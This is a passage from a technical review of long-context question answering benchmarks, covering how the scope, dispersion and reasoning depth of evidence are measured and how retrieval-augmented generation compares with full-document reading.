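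| (d) Growth in revenue | 0.1% | 0.66 | 3 |

Questions (a) and (c) have the same values even though one answer is copied and the other is freely worded, so the measures describe only evidence demand. They also distinguish (b) from (d), which a two-way label based on evidence groups together. The depth of (d) is 3 if subtracting the two figures and dividing by the earlier one count as separate steps, or 2 if the growth rate counts as one calculation.

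Scope and dispersion are both relative to document length. Two facts 7,000 tokens apart in a 10,000-token document have about the same dispersion as two that are 70,000 tokens apart in a 100,000-token one. If the length increases while scope and dispersion stay the same, there is more evidence to find and it is further apart.

### Results from 6,550 questions

Qin and colleagues assembled a benchmark called LURCH from existing tests, including LongBench v2, LongBench Pro and a lengthened version of HotpotQA. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 questions from 17 of those sources. Each remaining question concerns a naturally occurring English text of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer it without the text.

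The evidence was already marked in some sources. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted passages that might be useful, and the researchers widened each one to the full paragraph or table. They then gave only these passages to Gemini 3.7 Flash and kept the question if the model answered correctly all three times. The evidence for the median question makes up 0.66% of the text, and 65% of the questions have a depth of two or more.

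Four models answered each question three times with the full text: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers then fitted a regression:

expected score = σ(source + model + β₁ × length + β₂ × scope + β₃ × dispersion + β₄ × depth)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The source and model terms account for differences in dataset difficulty and model ability, so a property can't appear harmful merely because it is common in a hard dataset. Length, scope, dispersion and depth are on a logarithmic scale.

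The table shows how the predicted score changes when one property rises from its lower to its upper quartile within a source and the others stay the same. The two quartiles for depth are equal in eight sources, which adds zeros to its average, so the last column covers only the other nine sources.

| Property | Change in score, all sources (points) | 95% interval | Change in score, nine sources (points) |
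|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |

All three new properties are associated with lower scores, and scope and depth matter about as much as length. The changes are small given that the models averaged about 85%, though Qin and colleagues call the correlations strong. The properties also add little to predictions for individual questions, and most of what makes one question harder than another is still unexplained. Knowing the source and the model reduced the prediction error by 5.77% compared with always predicting the average score. Adding length brought the reduction to 5.83%, and adding the three properties brought it to 6.38%.

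Higher scope was associated with lower scores for three of the models, but with a score 1.55 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

In a second analysis, moving from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered the predicted score by 2.01 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.13 points when it was clustered. Scope showed a similar pattern, with a drop of 1.64 points for questions that need more of the text and 0.75 for those that need less. The corresponding difference for depth could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length on dispersed evidence and stays relatively stable otherwise, which somewhat overstates a difference of less than one point between the two drops.

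They also conclude that moderately high values on all three properties make a question harder than an extreme value on one. On the 164 questions that were above their source's median on every property but in the top tenth on none, models scored 5.4 points below their average for the source (95% interval −9.6 to −1.3). On the 345 questions that were in the top tenth on one property and not above the median on the others, they scored 2.8 points below it (−5.4 to −0.2). The intervals overlap widely, so the order could be the reverse. The low score on the 164 questions is also close to what the regression predicts by adding up the separate effects, so there is no clear sign that combining the properties adds further difficulty.

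Questions with both dispersed evidence and deep reasoning had the lowest scores of any combination, 8.0 points below average. However, 62% of them come from SciTrek, a test that involves counting and sorting facts across scientific articles. Scores on the 87 questions from other tests were only 2.3 points below average. As with the counting questions in NovelQA, one type of task accounts for much of the apparent effect.

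### Weak points in the measurements

The regression shows which properties are associated with low scores, but not which ones cause them. Deep questions from a given source may also have harder vocabulary or more confusing documents, and the estimated effect of depth would include any resulting loss.

Qin and colleagues left out sources that mainly test single-fact retrieval, so LURCH has few of the plainest extractive questions and can't be used to measure the gap between extractive and abstractive questions. About 35% of its questions still have a depth of one, but some of these need several facts. LURCH also has almost no questions that require most of a text. Two of ETHIC's tasks were candidates, but only five questions from them passed the filters, and the researchers dropped those.

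The check on the evidence probably hides some of the effect of depth. Where a source had not marked the evidence, a question was kept only if Gemini 3.7 Flash could reliably answer it from the extracted passages. This removes many questions that are hard to reason about even given the evidence. Gupta and colleagues, who set the number of hops when they created their questions, introduced the same bias with a similar filter.

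The extracted evidence may also include passages that a question doesn't need, because the instructions asked for anything "even tangentially related". Such passages can distort the measured dispersion, which depends heavily on the first and last passages. Suppose the only fact that a question needs is at token 80,000, so its dispersion should be 0. If the extracted evidence also includes a marginally relevant paragraph at token 10,000, the measured dispersion rises to about 0.70.

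Depth is the least certain measure. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, separately reconstructed the steps for every question after seeing the correct answer. They agreed on the depth in 65.6% of cases and differed by two or more steps in 2.8%. Two people then compared the reconstructions for 20 questions on which the models disagreed. One considered both acceptable for 18, while the other preferred Gemini's for 14 and GPT's for 3. The researchers used Gemini's depths throughout. Random errors in depth would normally weaken its measured association with scores, so the true association may be stronger than the one in the table.

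Depth seems to be distinct from the amount of evidence. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) took similar measurements of 6,834 question-and-answer pairs for training models on long texts. They found almost no correlation (0.07) between the number of evidence passages and the depth. However, they counted only the steps written out in the answer, so a hard question with a terse answer gets a depth of one.

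### Experiments on spacing, position and size

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested the effect of spacing directly. They gave models ten relevant items, such as rows in a table, and moved them further apart while keeping the items and the total length the same. On retrieval tasks, scores fell sharply as soon as irrelevant text separated the items, then declined more slowly. This is evidence that spacing itself causes errors, at least in models from 2024. The sharp early drop also supports measuring dispersion on a logarithmic scale, as Qin and colleagues do.

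Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, found that the distance between two necessary documents mattered much less than their position. They placed the two among 16 irrelevant documents and divided the 18 into a beginning, a middle and an end. Moving the two further apart within one of these parts usually changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points. But Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly with both documents at the beginning and only 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, which is closer to the lower result.

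The two studies are compatible if models read some parts of a text less reliably than others. The more widely the evidence is spread, the more likely it is that at least one piece falls in one of those parts. Dispersion would then partly reflect position, which the formula leaves out. Two neighbouring passages have a dispersion near 0 whether they are at the start of the text or in a part the model reads badly. But Zhang and colleagues tested mainly small models, and two documents in the same part were never more than five places apart.

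Hand-marked evidence also suggests that dispersion makes questions harder. In *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators recorded the pages needed to answer questions about PDF documents averaging 51 pages. Accuracy fell as the gaps between evidence pages grew and as the pages formed more separate clusters. The number of evidence pages predicted accuracy less well. These comparisons do not control for the type of question. Giving models the right pages helped the stronger ones less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.1 points, compared with 11.6 for the weaker Qwen3-VL-235B. Failure to find the pages therefore explains only a small part of Sonnet's errors on this test, and supplying the facts written on those pages helped it more.

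Scope combines the number of facts to find with the length of the passages that contain them, and these can have opposite effects. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) changed only the length of the relevant passage, keeping the question and answer the same. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% when the passage contained just the answer and 73% when it also included the database query and results behind it. GPT-4o rose from 77% to 98%. Both models scored at least 96% when given only the relevant passage, short or long, so the longer version mainly made the evidence easier to find. It also repeated the answer, which reduces dispersion as Goldman and colleagues define it. Higher scope can therefore make a question easier, which may be why Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on higher-scope questions.

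### What the measures leave out

The steps may be reconstructed only from facts in the evidence, so background knowledge never adds to the depth. NoLiMa's question about who has been to Saxony depends on one planted sentence, so its scope is tiny, its dispersion is 0 and its depth would probably be 1, the same as for a plain lookup. The depth does not include the geography a model needs to know to answer it, even though such questions proved much harder than plain lookups in long texts.

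The formula also leaves out obscured wording, which Goldman and colleagues included in dispersion, but researchers can measure it separately. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) checks how well a question's wording leads to its evidence in a collection of 18,619 pages. Searching for single words from the question typically returned about 4,000 pages. Searching for three-word phrases returned about one page but found only 51% of the evidence. A low share of evidence found this way would identify questions worded like NoLiMa's.

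Measuring only how much evidence a question needs and how it must be combined also leaves out misleading passages. *LongCrafter (2026)*, a method for generating training questions, has a model rate how much similar or competing material a text contains, how scattered the evidence is, and how much calculation the question needs. The RULER experiments with similar but irrelevant facts suggest that the first rating matters.

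Finally, scope measures the text that supports an answer, which can be much less than the text a model must check to find it. The five ordered strings in PredicateLongBench are neighbours, so their dispersion is 0 and their scope is close to 0, but a model may have to go through most of the list to find them. Depth can similarly understate the work of counting. Under LURCH's rules, counting all the kisses in a novel is one step after the individual lookups, so the depth is at most 2 however many kisses there are.

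## Systems that search first compared with models that read everything

Researchers can compare RAG with full-context reading to get a rough idea of how much text a system must read to answer a question, which the scope, dispersion and depth of the evidence don't show. If a RAG system does as well on a question as a model that reads the whole document, the few passages it retrieved were probably enough. If it does worse, the question needed evidence or surrounding text that the search didn't supply. In the pump manufacturer's report, the two should do equally well on the question about 2024 revenue, but full reading should do better on the question about which plant made the recalled pump.

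Comparing RAG with a model that reads the whole document can give a misleading picture of whether a question's evidence is scattered. Both systems may give the same answer because both are wrong. A model that handles long inputs badly can lose to RAG even on a question with widely scattered evidence. And when RAG does worse, a better search might have found the missing passages.

RAG makes it easier to measure r, the chance of finding all the evidence, because researchers can check whether the retrieved passages include the gold evidence instead of inferring r from a model's scores.

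### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues ran this check on MultiHop-RAG, a 2024 dataset of questions about 609 news articles. Each of its 2,255 answerable questions comes with two to four facts from different articles. The team cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the question.

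| Chunks retrieved | Questions with at least one needed fact (%) | Questions with every needed fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0 |
| 4 | 66 | 8 |
| 10 | 82 | 19 |
| 50 | 98 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 71 |

Much of the difference between the columns follows from arithmetic. In a sample of 50 questions, ten chunks contained about half of the individual facts. A search with an independent 50% chance of finding each fact will find at least one of three facts 88% of the time, but all three only 13% of the time.

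Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer the 50 sampled questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 10 retrieved chunks | 200 retrieved chunks | Source articles guaranteed present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 |

In the last column, the models read every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others, for a total of about 58,000 tokens. The RAG systems had to search all 609 articles for the facts. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the two conditions are not matched. The gaps of 26 to 34 points at ten chunks partly reflect the difficulty of finding the right articles, so they overstate what RAG would lose if both systems started from the same articles.

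Retrieving 200 chunks instead of ten closed between 62% and 76% of each gap. The 200 chunks were nearly as long as the full-reading input and contained every needed fact for 90% of the questions. The facts missing for the other 10% could explain most of the 8 to 12 points that remained. Each score also has a standard error of 5 to 7 points because there were only 50 questions.

Missing facts probably explain only part of the drop in scores. In a larger run of 200 questions, GLM-5.2 scored 14.5 points lower with 200 chunks than with the source articles, a small Nemotron model scored almost 20 points lower, and GPT-OSS-120B scored only 2 points lower. If the search found every fact about as often as in the smaller sample, GLM-5.2 and the Nemotron model must also have had trouble using the chunks they received.

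A model can also answer correctly without all the marked facts. Ten chunks contained every marked fact for 28% of the sampled questions, but GPT-5 got 60% right. It therefore answered at least 32% of the questions correctly from incomplete evidence. It may have guessed, remembered the news, or needed fewer facts than the dataset lists.

### The same papers for both systems

Banerjee and colleagues adapted QASPER to compare the two approaches on the same papers. They put each question's paper among ten others and added a clue to the question, either an author's surname or two or three words from the title. One system read all 11 papers, while the other searched them and received three paragraphs. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the 38 answerable questions. For the search system, it gives the score from the better of two ways of presenting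 the retrieved paragraphs.

| Model | All 11 papers | Three retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 53.9 |

All five models scored higher when they read the full text than when they searched first, by 5 to 13 points. Each question is worth 2.6 points, so the difference for GPT-5 amounts to two questions. The models answered the same 38 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be. However, three open models also scored higher with full reading, by 7 to 24 points on 150 answerable questions.

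The overall scores obscure this difference because they include unanswerable questions. With search and the plainer presentation of the paragraphs, the models wrongly refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% under full reading. But a model given three irrelevant paragraphs has good reason to call a question unanswerable, and that was the correct answer for 12 of the 50 questions. GPT-5 even had a higher overall score with search (55) than with full reading (48).

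A search that returns only three paragraphs also leaves little room for error, since many QASPER questions need evidence from more than one paragraph. Full reading's lead therefore doesn't show that a question requires the whole paper, because a search that returned ten paragraphs might have done as well. The sample is also too small to show whether RAG loses more on freely worded answers, since it has only 13 of those and 12 copied ones.

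### Correct answers with incomplete citations

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues therefore numbered the lines of the text and asked the models to cite the lines behind each answer. Their joint score counts an answer only if it is correct and the model cites every line that contains a needed fact. On MultiHop-RAG, with the source articles present, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly but had a joint score of 28%. The corresponding figures were 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

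A version of NoLiMa allowed a closer look at two-fact questions. The original test relies on the model's general knowledge for one of the facts, but this version states both in the text. For example, one line says that a character is vegan and another says that brandade is made with salted cod, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. The table shows how often models cited each fact.

| Model | Fact about the character (%) | Fact about the food or drink (%) |
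|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |

These rates only set limits on how often a model cited one fact and missed the other. GPT-4o cited the character without the food in at least 50.4% of cases (71.3 − 20.9). GPT-5 did so in at most 1.4%, because it cited the food in the other 98.6%.

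What GPT-4o learned about brandade in training may be part of the reason it left out the second fact, but probably not the only one. Banerjee and colleagues also planted false statements, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, which a model can't have learned elsewhere. If models left out the second fact only because they had already learned it, they should have cited these false statements more often than the true ones, but on average they cited them about 5 points less often. Their answers were still correct 69% of the time, down from 76%, perhaps because a model can get the answer right by naming the one character whose diet the text mentions.

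The joint score is less useful for comparing RAG with full reading. GPT-5's joint score was 34% with four retrieved chunks, higher than with the full articles, even though those chunks contained every needed fact for just 14% of the questions. This can happen because the scoring doesn't count a missing citation for a fact that the search missed, since the model has no line to cite.

Asking for citations also affects the accuracy of the answers. On MultiHop-RAG with the source articles present, it raised Sonnet's accuracy by 14 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 21. A weaker model may therefore score low partly because it has trouble answering and citing at the same time.

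### Comparisons by type of question

Earlier comparisons mostly reported overall scores. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that models that read the full text consistently beat RAG, but that the two approaches gave nearly identical answers to most questions. Many of these shared answers were wrong. A shared correct answer suggests that a few passages were enough, but if both answers were wrong, their agreement isn't evidence of how much text the question needed.

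On LongBench v2, whose question writers had to avoid simple lookups, reading the full input had no clear advantage over searching first in 2024. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 0.6 points lower with its best search setting than with the full input. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than with its whole window of 128,000 tokens. A RAG system can therefore suit questions that require more than a lookup, especially if its model reads long inputs poorly.

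LaRA, a 2025 benchmark, was designed to compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with full reading by task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that full reading did better on reasoning and comparison, while RAG was better at declining questions that the text doesn't answer. Full reading also did better on structured texts such as reports and papers. These results are what one would expect if abstractive questions need more of the document. But a model wrote LaRA's questions from isolated chunks, and *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says this makes them simpler and more local. It also notes that in the 128,000-token set, more than 75% of the reasoning questions about books begin with "why". LaRA's reasoning questions may therefore differ from its lookups more in wording than in how much evidence they require.

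SagaScale has 1,124 questions about 103 novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A model wrote the questions from encyclopedia pages and passages of the novels, and the researchers dropped any question that at least one of four strong models could answer without the book. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models that can read a million tokens.

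| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

The three stronger models scored 14 to 19 points higher when given the whole novel than when searching it repeatedly. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing, so the benefit of full reading depends on the model as well as the question.

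Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *HMARS*, on questions that should have been much harder for RAG. They wrote 195 questions about 29 documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens. Each question required at least four chunks of about 1,000 tokens, and the average was 8.6 chunks. They kept only questions for which a standard search, retrieving as many chunks as the question needed, missed at least half of the supporting chunks. GPT-5.1 answered from either 20 retrieved chunks or the whole document. In HMARS, their own system, small models check every part of the document for relevant pages and pass those pages to GPT-5.1.

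| Type of question | Number | 20 retrieved chunks (%) | Whole document (%) | HMARS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 73 | 82.2 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Comparison | 47 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Causes | 28 | 60.7 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Cross-reference | 28 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Inference | 19 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 92.0 |

Plain search beat full reading on all five question types. It led by six questions on synthesis and by only two or three on each of the other types. Overall, search answered about 76% of the questions correctly and full reading about 69%.

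When the search retrieved 20 chunks instead of ten, the share of supporting chunks it found rose from 33% to 57%, and the share of questions answered correctly rose from about 63% to 76%. HMARS supplied 99% of the supporting chunks but got 79.5% of the questions right, only about 3 points more. Many questions probably don't need all the chunks listed for them. GPT-5.1 both wrote the questions and listed the supporting passages, and it may have included some that only add detail.

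The results of SagaScale and HMARS probably differ largely because of how much text the search could retrieve. A single search in SagaScale returned three chunks of 512 tokens, or about 1,500 tokens from a novel of 250,000 or more. In the HMARS comparison, 20 chunks came to about 20,000 tokens, which is as long as the shortest documents. RAG scored below full reading in HMARS too when it retrieved only ten chunks. Whether RAG beats full reading on a test can therefore depend on the amount of text retrieved, a setting unrelated to the questions.

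### Poor search or a need for the whole document

When RAG does worse on abstractive questions, the search may have missed passages that a better search would find, or the question may depend on so much of the document that no short selection is enough. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by improving the search while keeping everything else the same.

Banerjee and colleagues did this with their QASPER questions. Their system searched all 281 papers in the collection and retrieved ten paragraphs. They then added each paper's title to its paragraphs in the search index, so that a clue such as "the Winograd Schemas paper" would match, but kept the format of the text given to the answering models the same. The search now found all the evidence for 61.0% of the questions, up from 43.5%. The table gives scores out of 100 on answerable questions. In the last column, the models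 read the right paper and ten others.

| Model | Plain search | Search with titles | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.3 | 60.7 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.7 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 73.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 52.3 |

This one change closed 38% to 73% of the gap, depending on the model, so poor search caused a large part of it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rest to lost context, such as definitions given elsewhere in the paper. That is plausible, but the search still missed some of the evidence for 39% of the questions, and those misses alone could account for the remaining 4 to 15 points.

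SagaScale provides similar evidence. It includes some questions that no model answered correctly after a single search. When models could search repeatedly, 72.6% of those questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A few of these successes may be luck, since many models tried each question, but most of the questions evidently didn't require reading the whole novel.

Banerjee and colleagues describe *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) as finding that a well-tuned single search can match elaborate multi-stage systems when both are allowed to pass on the same amount of text. This is a reason to doubt that complicated search is better, but it doesn't show how close RAG can come to full reading. Supporters of RAG sometimes cite the paper for the broader view that better search narrows the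 difference, though the experiment with titles is more direct evidence for that view.

The size of the improvement depends on what researchers change. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) cut papers at section boundaries and attached the headings to each chunk. This raised their search score on QASPER from 0.098 to 0.125, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, raised it to 0.165. The scores are low partly because QASPER's questions assume the reader knows which paper they are about, while this search covered all the papers. The study did not test whether the answers improved.

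Reranking also works better for one-passage questions than for two-passage ones. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many short chunks a search of a 1-million-character NoLiMa text must return to include all the evidence for every question. Ordinary search needed 104 chunks for one-hop questions and 920 for two-hop questions. With a reranker, the numbers fell to 1 and 149. Even 149 chunks make up only about 2% of the text. But a system that always retrieves ten chunks would, with the reranker, have all the evidence for the one-hop questions and miss some for the two-hop ones.

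RAG can also do worse even when it retrieves all the useful text. Banerjee and colleagues compared retrieved chunks that contained every planted fact with ordinary NoLiMa texts of about the same length, whose filler is irrelevant to the questions. GPT-5 scored up to 6 points higher with the retrieved chunks, and GPT-4o usually did better with them too, but GPT-4.1 scored 9 to 34 points lower at all five lengths. One possible reason is that search results distract models more than random passages do, as *UNREAL* reported.

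The order of the chunks also matters. Banerjee and colleagues kept the same retrieved chunks but moved the most relevant ones to the front. Accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and fell in two, though each comparison had only eight questions. Some of RAG's losses may therefore come from how a system orders its evidence. Searching more widely or giving the model more of the document would not fix such losses.

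### Questions that draw on every document

Some questions require every document in a collection. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask questions in *CorpusQA* such as which companies in a large set of financial reports have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. They extracted the figures from each document into a table and calculated the correct answers from it. The evidence is a tiny share of the text, often a few numbers per report, but leaving out any report can make the answer wrong.

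The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. In the last column, the model reads the collection piece by piece and keeps notes in a memory of fixed size. The two largest collections don't fit into its context window.

| Size of collection (tokens) | Full reading | RAG | Reading in pieces with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
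| 4 million | Too long | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| 10 million | Too long | 1.2 | 11.1 |

RAG trailed full reading by 24 points at 128,000 tokens and by 33 points at 1 million. At 10 million tokens, and in three of the four subject areas at 4 million, the search returned fewer chunks than there were documents, so even a perfect ranking would have left some documents out. Lu and colleagues point out that this made correct answers impossible, so the scores near zero don't measure how well the search ranked the chunks.

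Full reading also became much less reliable, with scores falling by almost 30 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. Lu and colleagues' method for calculating the correct answers suggests another approach. A system could first pull the relevant figures from each document into a table, which is an extractive task, and then compare them. It would still have to process every document, but no model would need to read them all at once.
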